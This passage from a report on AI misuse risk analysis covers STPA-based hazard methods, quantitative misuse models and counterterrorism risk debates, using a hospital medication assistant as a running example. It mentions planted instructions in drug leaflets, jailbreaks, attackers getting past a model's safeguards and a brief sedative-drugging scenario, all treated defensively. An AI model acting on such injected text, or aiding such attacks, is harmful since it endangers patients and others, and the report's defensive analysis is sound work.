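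This removes much of the handover problem in medical devices, since nobody has to convert a security team's exploitability rating into a probability. It also suits learned systems with few outputs, because the analysts don't need to know which odd phrase or planted instruction would make the model draft 50 mg. Every such cause leads to the same row of the table.

### Adding training to the control loop

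The assistant's control structure starts with a finished model, but many of a learned system's errors come from its data or training. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found the same gap in most of the 31 papers it surveyed, which applied STPA to systems with learned parts, most often autonomous vehicles. Only two of the papers modelled the system's development as well as its operation, and none examined the inside of the learned component. Five covered security as well as safety.

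DeepSTPA extends STPA by adding control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the model into its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. The method was tested on an automatic emergency braking system that had learned from numerical rewards in simulated driving. Ordinary STPA can identify the unsafe action of sending the wrong braking signal. DeepSTPA traced that action back to a developer who leaves a goal out of the reward, and to a layer whose settings discard too much detail from its input.

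There is little evidence that DeepSTPA works better. Its developers compared it with an earlier STPA study of emergency braking and rated their own results "comprehensive" and the earlier ones "partial", largely because DeepSTPA models more control actions. They also rated it slower, more expensive and more complex.

The braking study focused on developers' mistakes, but the longer control structure would help with misuse too. Suppose the company retrains the medication assistant on clinicians' edits to its drafts. Adding an edit to the training data is then a control action, and it is unsafe if the edit is wrong, whether it came from a tired clinician or from someone using a stolen password. Dividing the model into layers would probably help less, because engineers can't usually match one layer of a language model to a task such as reading a dose.

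### SAMD and false data in medical devices

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge et al., May 2026) presents a tool that automates much of STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning. The tool looks for ways to feed these devices false data. For example, a company may secure its app for recommending insulin doses, but patients connect the app to phones and glucose meters made by other companies. If someone alters a meter's readings, the app may calculate correctly and still recommend a dangerous dose.

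SAMD starts from the device's control structure and treats every connected component as a place where false data could enter. It reads the device's documents to identify the technologies the components use, and retrieves up to ten of the most recent published vulnerabilities for each. A language model selects the vulnerabilities that could let someone alter the data. The tool then writes a scenario for each one selected, from the attacker's first preparations to the effect on the patient.

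Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57, and the researchers confirmed 36 of those 57 (63%) as relevant. They had two other language models judge the 36 scenarios and counted a scenario as correct only if both models accepted every step.

| What the device does | Vulnerabilities selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
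|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| Measures bone density in CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| Assesses embryos for fertility treatment | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

The researchers report an average accuracy of 95.3%, but this is the mean of the five percentages in the last column, so the embryo software's single scenario counts as much as the 17 for eye disease. The judges accepted 32 of the 36 scenarios, or 89%. They checked only whether the steps were consistent with the device and the vulnerability, which is a much weaker test than trying the attack. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the results.

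To see what SAMD had missed, they checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities it had rejected and found none relevant. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If SAMD had wrongly rejected 12, a random sample of 22 would still have contained none of them about 5% of the time. SAMD can also miss components that manufacturers keep out of their public documents, and vulnerabilities older than the ten most recent.

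The tool's main advantage is speed. It analysed the eye disease software in about three minutes, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand, so a manufacturer could repeat the analysis whenever new vulnerabilities appear. But it depends on a catalogue of known weaknesses, and Young and Leveson hoped to make such catalogues less important. For the medication assistant, it might find a flaw in the software that copies leaflets, but it would probably miss a false instruction planted in a leaflet.

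According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), the safety frameworks of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method of finding hazards. Mylius suggests that STPA could provide one, and that a company could start by assigning one or two people to a single threat. His evidence is what the companies have published, so some may do more internally.

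### Choosing what to fix first

STPA produces a list of loss scenarios with no estimate of how likely each one is. This is a serious drawback for a hospital that can afford to fix only some of them.

Leveson and Thomas reply that engineers can calculate a probability of failure only for events that follow a random pattern, and that software and people don't follow one. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the most appropriate method when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. These are good reasons to distrust an invented probability for attacks, but they are less convincing for ordinary slips, because a hospital with a year of signed orders can count how often clinicians authorised a wrong dose and use the result to decide where to spend money.

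The hospital could instead rank scenarios by severity, because STPA records which loss each one leads to. This would rank an overdose above a late appointment, but every scenario that ends in an overdose would rank the same. The hospital could also count how many scenarios each control would block. If the team has found 12 routes to an overdose, and a dose check blocks nine of them while a ban on outside leaflets blocks two, the dose check looks like the better choice. However, a far-fetched route then counts as much as a common one, and an analyst can change the result by splitting one scenario into three.

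### Attackers' aims and stolen information

STPA-Sec requires analysts to look for deliberate causes but gives them little help in finding any. In *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, Altawairqi and Maarek (2019) object that the method doesn't capture what attackers intend or can do. They propose combining it with attack-defence trees.

The top of the tree contains only the attacker's aims, such as damaging a factory. In the middle, analysts ask, for each aim, how the attacker could tamper with each element of the control loop, including the controller, the sensors and the equipment that carries out commands. The bottom contains the weaknesses that would make this tampering possible. Analysts can also attach a profile of the attacker's skills and motives to avoid spending time on routes the attacker couldn't use.

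Altawairqi and Maarek illustrate this with the 2014 attack on a German steel mill. One hazard is an overheated furnace, and one unsafe control action is the computer closing the water pump while hot air is still entering. The analyst can then look for ways an attacker could make the computer do this, perhaps by giving it a false temperature reading. The control loop helps the analyst cover each part of the system, and the tree lays out the attacker's plan. One case can't establish whether the combination finds more attacks than either method alone.

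Young and Leveson deliberately consider attackers late, because a team that prepares for the wrong attacker may build the wrong defences. Adding attacker profiles in the fourth step keeps much of this advantage, since the team has already decided which states it must prevent.

The method can also miss attackers who only want information. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, point out that STPA-Sec examines control actions but not the channels that carry them, and leaves out anything that plays no part in control. For a vehicle's software update, for instance, it would lead an analyst to ask whether the car might accept an illegal request, but wouldn't lead directly to the threat of someone secretly reading the data in transit. At the hospital, an eavesdropper could learn which patients take blood thinners without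 affecting any orders.

Yu et al. therefore replaced the control structure with a diagram of how data moves through the system, in a method they named STPA-DFSec. They analysed a digital car key with both the control-structure version and their own, and concluded that theirs identifies information problems more directly. Other researchers had already suggested converting the control diagram into a data-flow diagram and applying threat modelling to it, but Yu et al. object that this conversion carries over the original diagram's omissions. Their version still belongs to the STPA family, and they recommend using it alongside the others. A hospital worried about both overdoses and leaks would then need two diagrams.

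### Mistakes and omissions in the diagram

The results also depend on the people who do the analysis. Altawairqi and Maarek say it is unsafe for the steel mill's computer not to open the water supply when the hot-air valve closes. But the constraint they derive from this forbids the computer from opening the water supply at that point, which is the opposite of what they need.

A careful reviewer can catch such a slip, because STPA links each constraint to the unsafe action it was derived from. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to write loss scenarios, to guide beginners who get stuck and help reviewers find gaps. This makes the last step of STPA depend less on the analyst's imagination.

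The analysis helps less when the control diagram is incomplete. Suppose some clinicians check the assistant's drafts by asking a general-purpose chatbot on their own phones. If the team doesn't know, the chatbot won't appear in the diagram, and the analysts could complete every later step without considering what happens when it gives a wrong answer. Interviews with clinicians might reveal the habit, but the team can't prove that it has found every connection.

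### Harm that happens outside the loop

The man who faked a sleep disorder to get a sedative is a harder case for the claim that the cause of an unsafe state doesn't matter. An overdose is dangerous whatever the motive, but the same order would be safe for an honest patient. His order is unsafe only because of what he intends to do with the sedative after he leaves the pharmacy, when no controller at the hospital can observe or stop him.

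Defenders of STPA can reply, as defenders of attack trees do, that the hospital can widen its analysis by naming the drugging as a loss and adding the pharmacy and the patient's home to the diagram. The clinician's false belief then appears as a faulty process model, caused by a lie in the feedback.

But correcting the clinician's belief might not prevent the loss. An examination could reveal that an honest patient has mistaken a breathing problem for insomnia, but it might not expose a good liar. Even if the man had insomnia, he could give the sedative to someone else. The accidental and deliberate causes now need different constraints, at least at the point where the clinician decides.

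The larger diagram suggests another constraint, that nobody should be able to swallow the sedative without noticing. The hospital could prescribe tablets containing a dye that colours a drink. The dye would help protect a victim whatever the patient's intentions, and would also warn someone who picked up the wrong glass by mistake. A general-purpose chatbot that explains how to drug someone has no equivalent of the dye, because the user can act on the explanation without using anything else the developer controls.

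## Estimating misuse in numbers

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would want to know before release whether its explanations of how to drug someone are likely to add one crime a year or a thousand. An attack tree measures effort and STPA produces scenarios without frequencies, so neither can be used to estimate this number. Some researchers think developers should still estimate it, even if only roughly.

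*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate misuse risk in numbers. Researchers at SaferAI led the work and published it in December 2025 with two companion papers, one by Touzet and colleagues that makes the case for risk modelling and one that applies the method to cyber attacks.

### The case for numbers

Developers of the most capable models mostly test what a model can do and add safeguards once it reaches a set level of ability. Murray and colleagues object that ability is only the source of the risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and what else they need to succeed. A developer that measures only ability can't tell how much harm a safeguard prevents.

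Building a numerical model requires people to write down their assumptions. Two experts may both call a risk "significant" while one imagines ten attackers and the other a thousand. Writing those figures down shows them where they disagree. Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded damage barely changes, its makers have to look for the mistake.

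Numbers also allow comparison with other industries. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator could set a similar limit for AI misuse only if someone could estimate how often it happens. Some security analysts object that attacks have no stable probability to estimate, which applies to every figure below.

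### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The method starts with a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Even short lists of each gave Murray and colleagues 560 combinations, so they kept only those that were plausible, had happened before and seemed likely to change with AI. They accept that this favours familiar attacks over new ones.

Analysts then break the scenario into the number of attackers $N$, the attempts $a$ each makes in a year, the steps an attempt must complete and the damage $c$ from a successful attack. If $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ after completing the steps before it, the expected yearly loss is

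$$R = N \times a \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n) \times c$$

This is one line of the risk sum from the start of the report, with the frequency split into parts that people can estimate separately.

Suppose 50 criminal groups attack hospitals with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Each group makes four attempts a year. A group has a 0.5 chance of getting into the network, 0.4 of running its program there, 0.5 of reaching the patient records and 0.5 of locking them. A successful attack costs the hospital 2 million dollars:

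$$50 \times 4 \times (0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5) \times 2 = 20 \text{ million dollars a year}$$

Now suppose an AI model helps the groups write programs that hospital defences don't recognise, so the chance of running one rises to 0.6. The loss rises to 30 million. If the model also saves enough time for six attempts instead of four, the loss reaches 45 million. The developer can use the same sum to compare safeguards:

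| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Yearly loss (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 5% | 20 |
| AI helps groups run their program | 200 | 7.5% | 30 |
| AI also allows six attempts per group | 300 | 7.5% | 45 |
| The model refuses to help with the program | 300 | 5% | 30 |
| Account bans cut attempts to five per group | 250 | 7.5% | 37.5 |

The refusals save 15 million dollars a year and the bans 7.5 million, so the developer should work on refusals first if the two cost the same. But the table keeps the number of groups at 50. Murray and colleagues acknowledge they don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although better odds would probably attract more people. Ten more groups would raise the 45 million to 54 million.

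Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the steps. Smaller steps show where AI helps most, and some are easier to match to a test. But an expert may know roughly how often groups get into hospital networks without knowing every way they do it. If analysts ask separately about stolen passwords and software flaws, the total may leave out break-ins that relied on a bribed employee.

### From test scores to the chance of each step

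The analysts first estimate every quantity for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which suggests he was paying attention, but the test covered only one person.

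They then need evidence of how AI changes each quantity. The most direct evidence would come from trials that measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases a person's chance of causing harm. Such trials are expensive, and their results quickly become outdated because developers keep releasing new models. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks that anyone can run cheaply on each new model.

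Experts have to estimate how an AI's benchmark score relates to the chance of breaking into a hospital's network. The analysts order the benchmark tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each one, they ask how likely a step in the attack would be to succeed if that were the hardest task the AI could reliably do. In the ransomware example, experts might say 0.45 for an easy task and 0.6 for a hard one. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, but the analysts can reuse the answers for later models.

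In the last stage, the analysts combine everything in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others. The benchmark scores affect the number of attackers, their attempts, the steps and the damage. A program draws a value for each quantity from one expert's range and calculates the loss. It repeats this many times with different draws and experts.

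Small uncertainties build up. If each of the four chances in the 45 million case could be 0.1 higher or lower, the loss could be anywhere from 19 to 91 million. Random draws seldom put all four at the same extreme, so the program would report a narrower likely range. That range would be too narrow if an expert overestimated all four chances or underestimated all four.

The range also describes uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. An average of 20 million dollars a year could mean ten ordinary attacks every year or one attack a century that costs 2 billion. Murray and colleagues want analysts to model such rare disasters separately.

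### The cyber misuse study

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine of these models. It takes the steps from ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional cyber attacks that MITRE maintains alongside ATLAS. It measures harm only in money, though an attack on a hospital or a power grid can also kill people.

The study compares three levels of AI: no AI useful to attackers, the best AI available by October 2025, and a hypothetical system that "saturates" two benchmarks by reliably completing all their tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. In the results the researchers used, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 12.5% of the BountyBench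 flaws. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study's "current" estimates describe the situation a year ago.

| Attack | Attacker | Estimated loss with 2025 AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails to redirect invoice payments | An amateur | Higher, with the largest rise |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Higher |
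| Flooding a service until it stops | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large firm | About ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | A leading cyber-capable institution | Higher |
| Sabotage of a much larger electricity company | A leading cyber-capable institution | Higher |
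| Spying on a weapons maker | A leading state's top cyber unit | Lower |

The estimated losses were even higher at saturation. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor explained most of the rise across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of change, partly because more attempts expose a group to the police.

The two falls are odd, since an attacker who finds an AI tool useless can stop using it. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The estimators thought that 2025 tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same. For instance, the study calculates the average of quantities such as the number of attackers as

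$$\mu = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{best guess} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

With a best guess of 10 and a range from 1 to 100, the average is 23.5. If an estimator keeps the best guess but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. Some of the apparent fall in spying may therefore come from narrower ranges in the estimates.

### Who made the estimates, and how far they spread

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI. Nine agreed, and they covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to take on different professional backgrounds. A human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values. A language model therefore supplied the estimates of what AI adds in the other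 eight scenarios.

The simulated estimates for the ransomware attack were:

| Quantity | AI level | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Groups | Saturated | 5 | 18 | 64 |
| Attempts per group a year | 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Attempts per group a year | Saturated | 72 | 250 | 712 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15.1% |
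| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Saturated | 1.3% | 4.4% | 17.6% |
| Yearly loss (millions of dollars) | 2025 | 9 | 103 | 1,749 |
| Yearly loss (millions of dollars) | Saturated | 30 | 196 | 2,910 |

The most likely loss almost doubles from 2025 AI to saturation, but the high estimate for 2025 is about 200 times the low one. That range is too wide for setting a sensible spending limit. Comparing the two levels may be more reliable than using either figure alone, because some uncertainties affect both. For example, if there are 50 such groups instead of 12, both losses rise.

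For the world without AI, the researchers multiplied 10 groups, 200 attempts, a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about 0.8 million dollars to get 102 million a year. This figure is a product of best guesses, while the 103 million in the table is the most common result of a simulation with long, uneven tails. The two are therefore not comparable, and their closeness does not show that 2025 AI adds almost nothing.

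The nine human experts expected a much larger rise than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of each step, with an average difference within 6%, but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human answers had problems too. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure with AI that was only a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

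Baseline data on crime are also poor, since attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. To estimate the average ransom per attack, the researchers multiplied a survey figure of 106,000 dollars by about five, the ratio of the mean demand to the median in an earlier survey, and assumed that 30% of victims pay. This gives 165,000 dollars. As a check, they scaled up their ransom total to cover all such criminals and got 600 million dollars a year, reasonably close to the 813 million recorded worldwide in 2024. But this check covers only ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the loss in their model. The rest is the cost of recovery.

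The link from benchmarks to attacks is weaker still. Neither benchmark tests persuasive writing, although phishing showed the largest rise with 2025 AI. For ransom negotiations, the researchers used Cybench partly because it includes tasks on encryption. Their ranking of tasks by difficulty causes another problem. Codex solved five of the 47 BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Under their conversion rule, this counted as solving the first 14. The estimators therefore had to imagine a system that could do 12 tasks Codex had failed, but not three harder ones it had completed.

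The study also leaves out improvements in defences and assumes that attackers can get past every safeguard on the AI model. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that attackers get access to the model's dangerous abilities. In the hospital example, this factor should apply only to the 25 million dollars that AI adds. If half the groups get access, the loss is $20 + 0.5 \times 25 = 32.5$ million dollars, because the other groups still attack without AI.

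Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, including whether to release a model. They think the results can still help people set priorities and see whether a risk is rising or falling. The fall in spying suggests caution even about the direction, unless someone has checked how the estimators chose their ranges.

### A measured result from biology

Murray and colleagues hope to test their method by predicting the results of uplift trials before anyone runs them. A trial in biology shows why such checks matter. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

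Among participants with language models, 5.2% completed the central set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference of about one person. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a novice without one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

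Models from that period did well on written biology tests, so an expert who relied on those scores could easily have predicted a larger effect. This is a good reason to doubt the cyber study's step from benchmarks to real attacks. But the trial doesn't show that uplift was zero, because so few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

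A trial of novices is weaker evidence of how much an AI model would help skilled people, because different steps hold them back. Suppose a project needs both a good plan and careful manual work, and the model raises the chance of a good plan from 0.2 to 0.6. For a novice with a 0.05 chance of doing the manual work, the chance of success rises from 1% to 3%, which a small trial would struggle to detect. For someone with a 0.8 chance of doing it, the chance of success rises from 16% to 48%. But the model would add little if that skilled person could already plan well, and a trial of novices can't distinguish between these cases.

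The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Newer ones may help with steps where the older ones didn't, and people may have become better at using them. This still appears to be the only published randomised trial of novices doing such work in a physical laboratory, so we have no measured figure for skilled people using 2026 systems to put into a risk model. Even a perfect trial wouldn't measure how many people want to try. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the baseline.

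### A residual-risk score for AI agents

Misuse can also mean attacking an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of actions with little human approval. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a score that an agent's owner can use to estimate its residual risk. They first trace how a failure spreads. In a bank's loan agent, for example, a corrupted record could lead to a bad decision, which a late review fails to catch before it affects a customer. They then calculate

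$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{F \times R_i \times E \times S \times A}{K}$$

$F$ is how often the threat arises, $R_i$ how exposed the path is, $E$ how easily someone can exploit it, $S$ the severity of the final harm and $A$ how far the harm spreads. $K$ is the effectiveness of the controls, which they define as

$$K = \frac{\text{chance of catastrophe under the baseline controls}}{\text{chance of catastrophe under the chosen controls}}$$

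Karim and colleagues find these two chances with a Markov model, in which the agent moves at set rates between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. The agent can't leave the catastrophic state. If better controls halve the chance of reaching it within the chosen time, $K$ is 2 and the score halves. The model is better than rating a control "four out of five", because the owner can see whether faster detection or faster containment would help more.

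None of these values comes from measurements of a working agent. Karim and colleagues assign the five terms in the numerator and calculate $K$ from transition rates that they also supply as defaults. They leave replacing expert-assigned values with measured ones to future work. The owner also chooses the weight of a separate penalty for time when the agent is in trouble and nobody can see it.

Their two examples show how much the assigned values matter. Over 0.75 seconds, the controls on a warehouse robot reduce its chance of catastrophe from about 77% to 51%, so $K$ is 1.53. For the loan agent, the chance falls from about 30% to 22%, and $K$ is 1.34. The robot scores about 2.56 million and the loan agent about 0.97 million, in no particular unit, so the robot's score is 2.65 times as high. The product of the robot's assigned severity and spread is 2.64 times the loan agent's, so these two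 values account for almost the whole difference.

Karim and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations of each example and got averages close to the original scores. The simulations used the same assumptions, so they were mainly a check on the arithmetic.

Each score covers one attack path, so it can fall even when attackers have only switched to another path.

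## Managing misuse without probabilities

Counterterrorism analysts are familiar with the problem of a risk score that falls only because attackers have moved elsewhere. They have argued for almost twenty years about whether anyone can usefully estimate the likelihood of a deliberate act.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took up a method that engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. For each possible attack, its analysts multiplied three quantities:

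$$\text{Risk} = T \times V \times C$$

$T$ (threat) is the probability of the attack, $V$ (vulnerability) is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and $C$ is the consequence if it does. Ezell and colleagues defended this method in 2010, arguing that a probability expresses what an analyst currently knows. An analyst can therefore assign one to a terrorist's plans, as to an earthquake, without believing that terrorists act at random.

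Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already objected that the three quantities depend on each other. Attackers look for targets where they expect to succeed, so a defence that lowers the vulnerability ($V$) of one target can raise the threat ($T$) to another. Cox also argued that a defender can't use the scores to work out how best to divide a budget.

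### When the attacker switches targets

Suppose a hospital group runs the medication assistant (target A) and an older system for repeat prescriptions (target B). A successful attack on A costs 100 patient-days and one on B costs 80. Half of all attacks succeed, and in the past 60% were on A and 40% on B. The expected loss per attack is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 80 = 46$$

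The group has the resources to harden A, which would cut the success rate there to 0.1. If the 60 to 40 split continues, the expected loss falls to $6 + 16 = 22$, less than half of what it was.

Now suppose the attacker studies the defences and picks the target where he expects to do the most harm. Before the hardening he attacks A, where the expected loss is 50 patient-days. Afterwards the expected loss at A is only 10, so he moves to B, where it is 40. The hardening saves 10 patient-days per attack instead of the 24 that the group expected.

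The same money might instead cut the success rate at both targets to 0.25. The past split makes this look slightly worse than hardening A, but it works much better against an attacker who switches:

| Assumption about the attacker | No new defence | Harden A | Protect both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the past split | 46 | 22 | 23 |
| Picks the most damaging target | 50 | 40 | 25 |

Cox recommends calculations like the one in the bottom row. For each defence, the defender works out the attacker's best response, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm. A chapter on bioterrorism, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, adds a third stage in which the defender limits the damage after the attack. This helps only if the defender prepared for it in the first stage, for example by stocking hospitals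 with an antidote.

### What attackers know

Publishing a risk estimate can also make it wrong. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, because he expects them to be well defended, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. He then picks the third, and the ranking is wrong because he read it. A less confident attacker might treat the ranking as advice and choose the top attack, which would make even a random ranking correct.

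Secrecy doesn't solve this, since attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack on one port has a 30% chance of success and an attack on a second port has a 60% chance. A successful attack on either port kills a million people. The defender can cut that toll to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at each. If the attacker simply prefers the better odds, the defender should spend everything on the second port.

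But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether his attack on the second port would work. He has a 40% chance of learning that it wouldn't, in which case he attacks the first port instead. Protecting only the second port now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both saves 576,000. The defender's experts gave accurate probabilities, but these left out what the attacker would learn later. Someone planning to attack the medication assistant could likewise test planted instructions on a similar model at home.

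Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox made up these figures for two methods of attack:

| Attackers | Method 1 succeeded | Method 2 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against method 1. But method 2 works about twice as often for both groups, and looks weak only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. If the new defences push everyone towards method 2, each group's success rate roughly doubles. Because the figures are made up, the example proves that this mistake is possible but not how common it is.

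Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts forecast political events slightly worse than random guesses did. His findings are weaker evidence about common attacks on software. A company that logs thousands of jailbreak attempts a day can probably predict the next day's number quite well, at least until it changes its defences.

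Official reviewers mostly sided with the critics. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, examined the DHS's assessment of 28 possible biological weapons and advised the department not to use it. Experts had supplied the probability of each terrorist decision, but the committee thought this probability should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise thinking about terrorism, but called their product "not an adequate calculation tool". It rated the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes close to the state of the art because they use extensive data and analysts have checked them against real events.

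The 2008 committee still considered probability theory suited to the task. The critics accept that analysts can reason about what attackers will do, but object to treating the attackers' choices as fixed before considering the defences. This objection applies to Bayesian network estimates of misuse whenever experts supply the number of attackers as a fixed input.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

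Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced in 2009, uses probabilities but derives them through the analysis. Game theory often assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) rejects this assumption as unrealistic. The analyst instead supports only one side and treats the opponent's aims and beliefs as uncertain.

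In the hospital example, the analyst assumes that the attacker multiplies each target's value to him by its chance of success and picks the higher result. The analyst doesn't know those values, so a program draws thousands of possible attackers from a range that the analyst considers plausible, and works out what each would do under each defence. If $q_A(d)$ and $q_B(d)$ are the shares that choose each target under defence $d$, and $s_A(d)$ and $s_B(d)$ are the success rates, the expected loss per attack is

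$$R(d) = q_A(d) \times s_A(d) \times 100 + q_B(d) \times s_B(d) \times 80$$

Suppose 60% of the simulated attackers value A more than B, and 10% value it more than five times as much. With no new defence, 60% choose A and the expected loss is 46, as before. Hardening A makes success there a fifth as likely as at B, so only the 10% still choose A. The expected loss is then $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 80 = 37$. Protecting both targets leaves success equally likely at both, so 60% still choose A and the expected loss is 23.

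The 10% is a guess, but the group can choose a defence without an exact figure. Hardening A alone would be better only if more than about 57% of attackers stayed with A, which would mean that almost everyone who preferred A valued it at least five times as much. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim in similar terms, as a distribution over the opponent's actions from which the analyst can find the best decision.

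The method requires the analyst to know which options the attacker sees, including doing nothing, and to have a plausible range for what he values, what each attack costs him, and what he believes about the defences. This may be feasible for a dismissed employee or an extortion gang. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists the method as a way to evaluate the possible choices of one or a few intelligent adversaries. It is harder to apply to a public chatbot, because the millions of users have very different motives and some of their options are jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet.

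Brown and Cox prefer not to choose a single distribution when the defender has so little evidence for one. They would list the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choose the defence with the smallest expected loss under the worst of them. In the hospital example, both methods favour protecting both targets. The methods can lead to different choices when the worst case is very bad but seems unlikely, because a defender who considers only the worst case may spend heavily on defending against an attack that hardly anyone would attempt.

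### Protection without a forecast

Gutfraind and Bier think that developers can do much of this work without forecasting at all. They drew on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields, and divided them into five groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Structural | Safety margins, separated components, several layers of defence |
| Reactive | Early warning, automatic containment, incident teams |
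| Formal | Checklists, fault trees, simulation |
| Against adaptive adversaries | Decoys, deception, unpredictable checks |
| Long-term | Research, prototypes, releasing a product in stages |

Many of the techniques in the catalogue need neither a full list of possible events nor their frequencies. An engineer who makes a lift cable much stronger than its expected load requires doesn't have to predict every way people might overload the lift. But the catalogue also includes failure mode and effects analysis, which lists possible failures, and choosing between actions using estimated probabilities.

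For the medication assistant, a margin could be a dose limit set well below the level that injures people. If a patient would be in danger above 10 mg a day, the ordering program could block anything above 6 mg. Accidental errors vary in size, and the limit would block most of the large ones. An attacker would aim just below the limit, so a dose of that size must be harmless even if he reaches it every time. The limit also has to apply to the day's total, or he could place two orders of 6 mg.

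Containment limits how far an attack can spread. The company could let a newly changed leaflet influence only 20 orders before a pharmacist reviews it. A false dose could then reach at most 20 patients, however often anyone attacks that leaflet. The whole library also needs a limit, because otherwise an attacker could change 50 leaflets and affect 1,000 orders.

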